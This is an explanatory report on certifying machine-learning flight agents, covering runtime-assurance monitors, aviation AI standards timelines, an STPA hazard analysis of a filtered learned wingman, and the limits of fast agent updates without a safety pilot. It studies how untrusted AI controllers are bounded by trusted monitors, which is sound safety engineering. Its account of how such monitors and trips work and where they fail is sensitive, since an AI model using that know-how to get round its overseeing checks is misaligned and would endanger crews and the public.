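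Isolating the agent behind a trusted monitor should make updates faster. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published in 2021 by the American standards body ASTM, describes how to build such a system. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at the design stage. The 2021 edition remains active, and JSA, Japan's standards association, lists it in the contents of ASTM's 2026 volume. According to *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, the standard's title once referred only to unmanned aircraft. It now covers aircraft in general, which suits converted aircraft that may fly both with and without a crew.

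The FAA's roadmap treats runtime assurance as promising but unproven. It raises the questions of how to know the monitor is correct, and why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't flying the aircraft in the first place. The second question is fairly easy to answer for a fighter, because a program that levels the wings and flies home can't win a dogfight. It is much harder for a cargo helicopter, because a conventional program that can avoid hills, return home and land can already do most of a delivery. A learned agent would have to offer a clear benefit to justify the extra evidence needed to approve it.

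New standards would cover the software itself, but they are arriving slowly. SAE International and EUROCAE, American and European bodies that write aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019. Its gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explains why engineers cannot reliably apply existing standards to AI. The committee is now writing a standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the two bodies' briefing to the FAA, reports that a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and gives June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

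The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning, in which software learns from examples with known answers, so it will not apply to agents like those on the X-62A, which were trained by reinforcement learning. It also goes no higher than level C, and an agent that alone flies an uncrewed fighter would probably need a higher level. The committee plans to include reinforcement learning in a second issue, and a report on what the standard would need to cover it is due in June 2027. An authority could use the first issue sooner for a less critical part of a conversion, such as a program that recognises a landing pad and leaves the decision to a pilot.

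The regulators' own plans have a similar timescale. In 2024 the FAA thought harmonised methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029. The research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still calls for new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

In Europe, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and a second proposal was to apply them to each area of aviation in 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In June 2026 the agency also published a proposed third issue of its guidance. These civil aviation rules do not bind air forces, but EASA's (2026) warning that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough applies to conversions too. The agency tells authorities to ask whether the person's role is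 realistic when something goes wrong. EASA and the FAA have also agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of certification and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

### A hazard analysis of a learned wingman

In 2022, Hobbs and colleagues showed how engineers might examine a learned agent whose code they cannot trace. They studied Have Leash, a hypothetical test in which an agent joins formation with a crewed jet while a filter corrects its commands. They used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for dangerous commands as well as broken parts.

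The analysts first listed the losses they wanted to avoid, such as a death, a damaged aircraft or a failed mission. They then identified six hazards that could lead to those losses, including flying too close to another aircraft, losing control and leaving the permitted airspace. Next they drew a diagram of the commands that people and systems send to one another. For each command, they asked what would happen if it were wrong, missing, too early or too late, or if it lasted too long or ended too soon. Finally, they worked out how each unsafe action could happen and wrote a requirement to prevent it.

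Some of the unsafe actions involve the agent, which might command a turn towards the lead jet or send its command late because its clock has drifted. Others could happen even if the agent worked perfectly. The filter might take too long to calculate a safe command. An engineer might turn the filter off and then turn it back on when the jet is already outside its boundary. One program might send a speed in feet per second to another that uses knots. A speed of 300 feet per second is about 178 knots, so if the second program treated the number as 300 knots, the jet would fly almost 70 percent too fast, even though every part was working.

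Because of the analysis, the team also added signals showing the pilot what the agent and filter were doing, and a check that the jet starts each test far enough from the boundary and the lead aircraft for the filter to protect it.

Many of the resulting requirements depend on the safety pilot. The switch that selects who controls the jet must default to the pilot if the filter sends no command, or if either the switch or the monitor that runs the safety trips develops a fault. On an aircraft with no one aboard, each of these defaults would leave nobody in control. The table lists some of the pilot's duties and what could replace them.

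| What the safety pilot must do | What an empty aircraft would need |
|---|---|
| Take over when the filter or the switch fails | A second trusted controller that can fly and land the aircraft |
| Check the instruments against the view outside | Sensors that do not share the same faults |
| Keep the lead jet in sight, and step in if it is out of sight for too long | Reliable tracking of the lead jet, and a rule for breaking away |
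| Watch for the lead jet's wake, which the filter does not know about | A model of the wake in the filter, or a wider separation |
| End the test early if unwell or distracted | Health checks on the computers, and on any remote operator's readiness |

The pilot's view outside is probably the hardest to replace. The agent, the filter and the trips all rely on the aircraft's own reports of its position. If those reports are badly wrong on one flight in 10,000, and a pilot looking out catches 99 percent of the errors, an error goes unnoticed on one flight in a million. Without the pilot, it would be one in 10,000, and adding more monitors that use the same reports would not reduce that.

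Hobbs and colleagues assumed at least two people aboard, a safety pilot and a test engineer who switches the agent on and off. The lone pilot of a VENOM F-16 would have to do both jobs or leave one to someone on the ground. The team described the requirements as work in progress and did not estimate how likely each unsafe action is. The analysis is useful for finding requirements before anyone builds the system, when they are easier to meet, but it can't show that the list is complete.

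### Updating an agent within hours

According to AFRL, the X-62A's safety trips let engineers fly an updated agent within hours without airworthiness problems. Under the FAA's approach, each new version of a learned system would need its own safety assurance.

The faster method is presumably justified because the approval already assumes a bad agent. If the trips and the pilot can keep the jet safe whatever the agent commands, a new agent adds no danger that the approval doesn't already cover. Engineers can therefore replace the agent freely as long as they don't change the trips, the envelope or the connection to the controls. This argument is sound for the X-62A, which flies over a test range with a pilot who is ready for an agent to misbehave.

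Without the safety pilot, the argument no longer works as it stands, because a trip would leave nobody flying the jet. The Air Force could add a conventional backup program that recovers the jet after any trip, avoids other traffic and lands. Engineers could still change the agent within hours, but not the backup, because the backup and its sensors would have to provide all the evidence for approval that once came from the pilot. The backup would be a large piece of flight-critical software, much bigger than a system that only has to steady the jet for a few seconds until a pilot takes over.

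How quickly updates can be approved also depends on where the aircraft flies. The Air Force already flies empty QF-16s over the sea and can destroy one it can no longer control, so it could reasonably allow quick updates to an uncrewed jet on a similar range. Over a city, losing the aircraft is not an acceptable way to deal with a bad update.

The risk also grows with the number of aircraft that run the same software. The X-62A is a single jet, so a flawed agent can endanger only that jet and those near it. If the Air Force sent the same update to 100 converted fighters overnight, all of them could have the same fault by morning. It could limit the damage by updating five jets first and the rest a week later, but it would lose some of the speed that made isolation attractive.

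### What civil authorities have approved

The FAA has approved much less than companies have demonstrated with converted aircraft. Civil operators fly surplus UH-60A Black Hawks in the FAA's restricted category, which permits special purposes such as firefighting but limits flights over crowded areas. The FAA's approval of Moog's autopilot for these helicopters covers flights with a crew aboard, so it does not allow firefighting without one. In 2024, Sikorsky and Rain, a firefighting technology company, demonstrated that an optionally piloted Black Hawk could find a small fire and drop water on it, but the demonstration didn't authorize operators to do the same in ordinary service.

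Cargo conversions have taken a different route to approval. Reliable Robotics, a Californian company two of whose engineers contributed to Cook and colleagues' paper, is automating the Cessna Caravan, a single-engined aeroplane that many small freight operators use. In 2023 the FAA accepted the company's certification plan, which establishes the evidence the company must still supply before the aircraft can be approved to carry freight. Late that year a Caravan flew with nobody aboard while a remote pilot supervised it.

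Cook and colleagues point out that airworthiness is separate from the approval of an operation and the qualification of the people who run it. An uncrewed Caravan with a certified airframe and software could still have to stay on the ground because the FAA had not approved its remote pilot's training or its method of avoiding other aircraft on its route.
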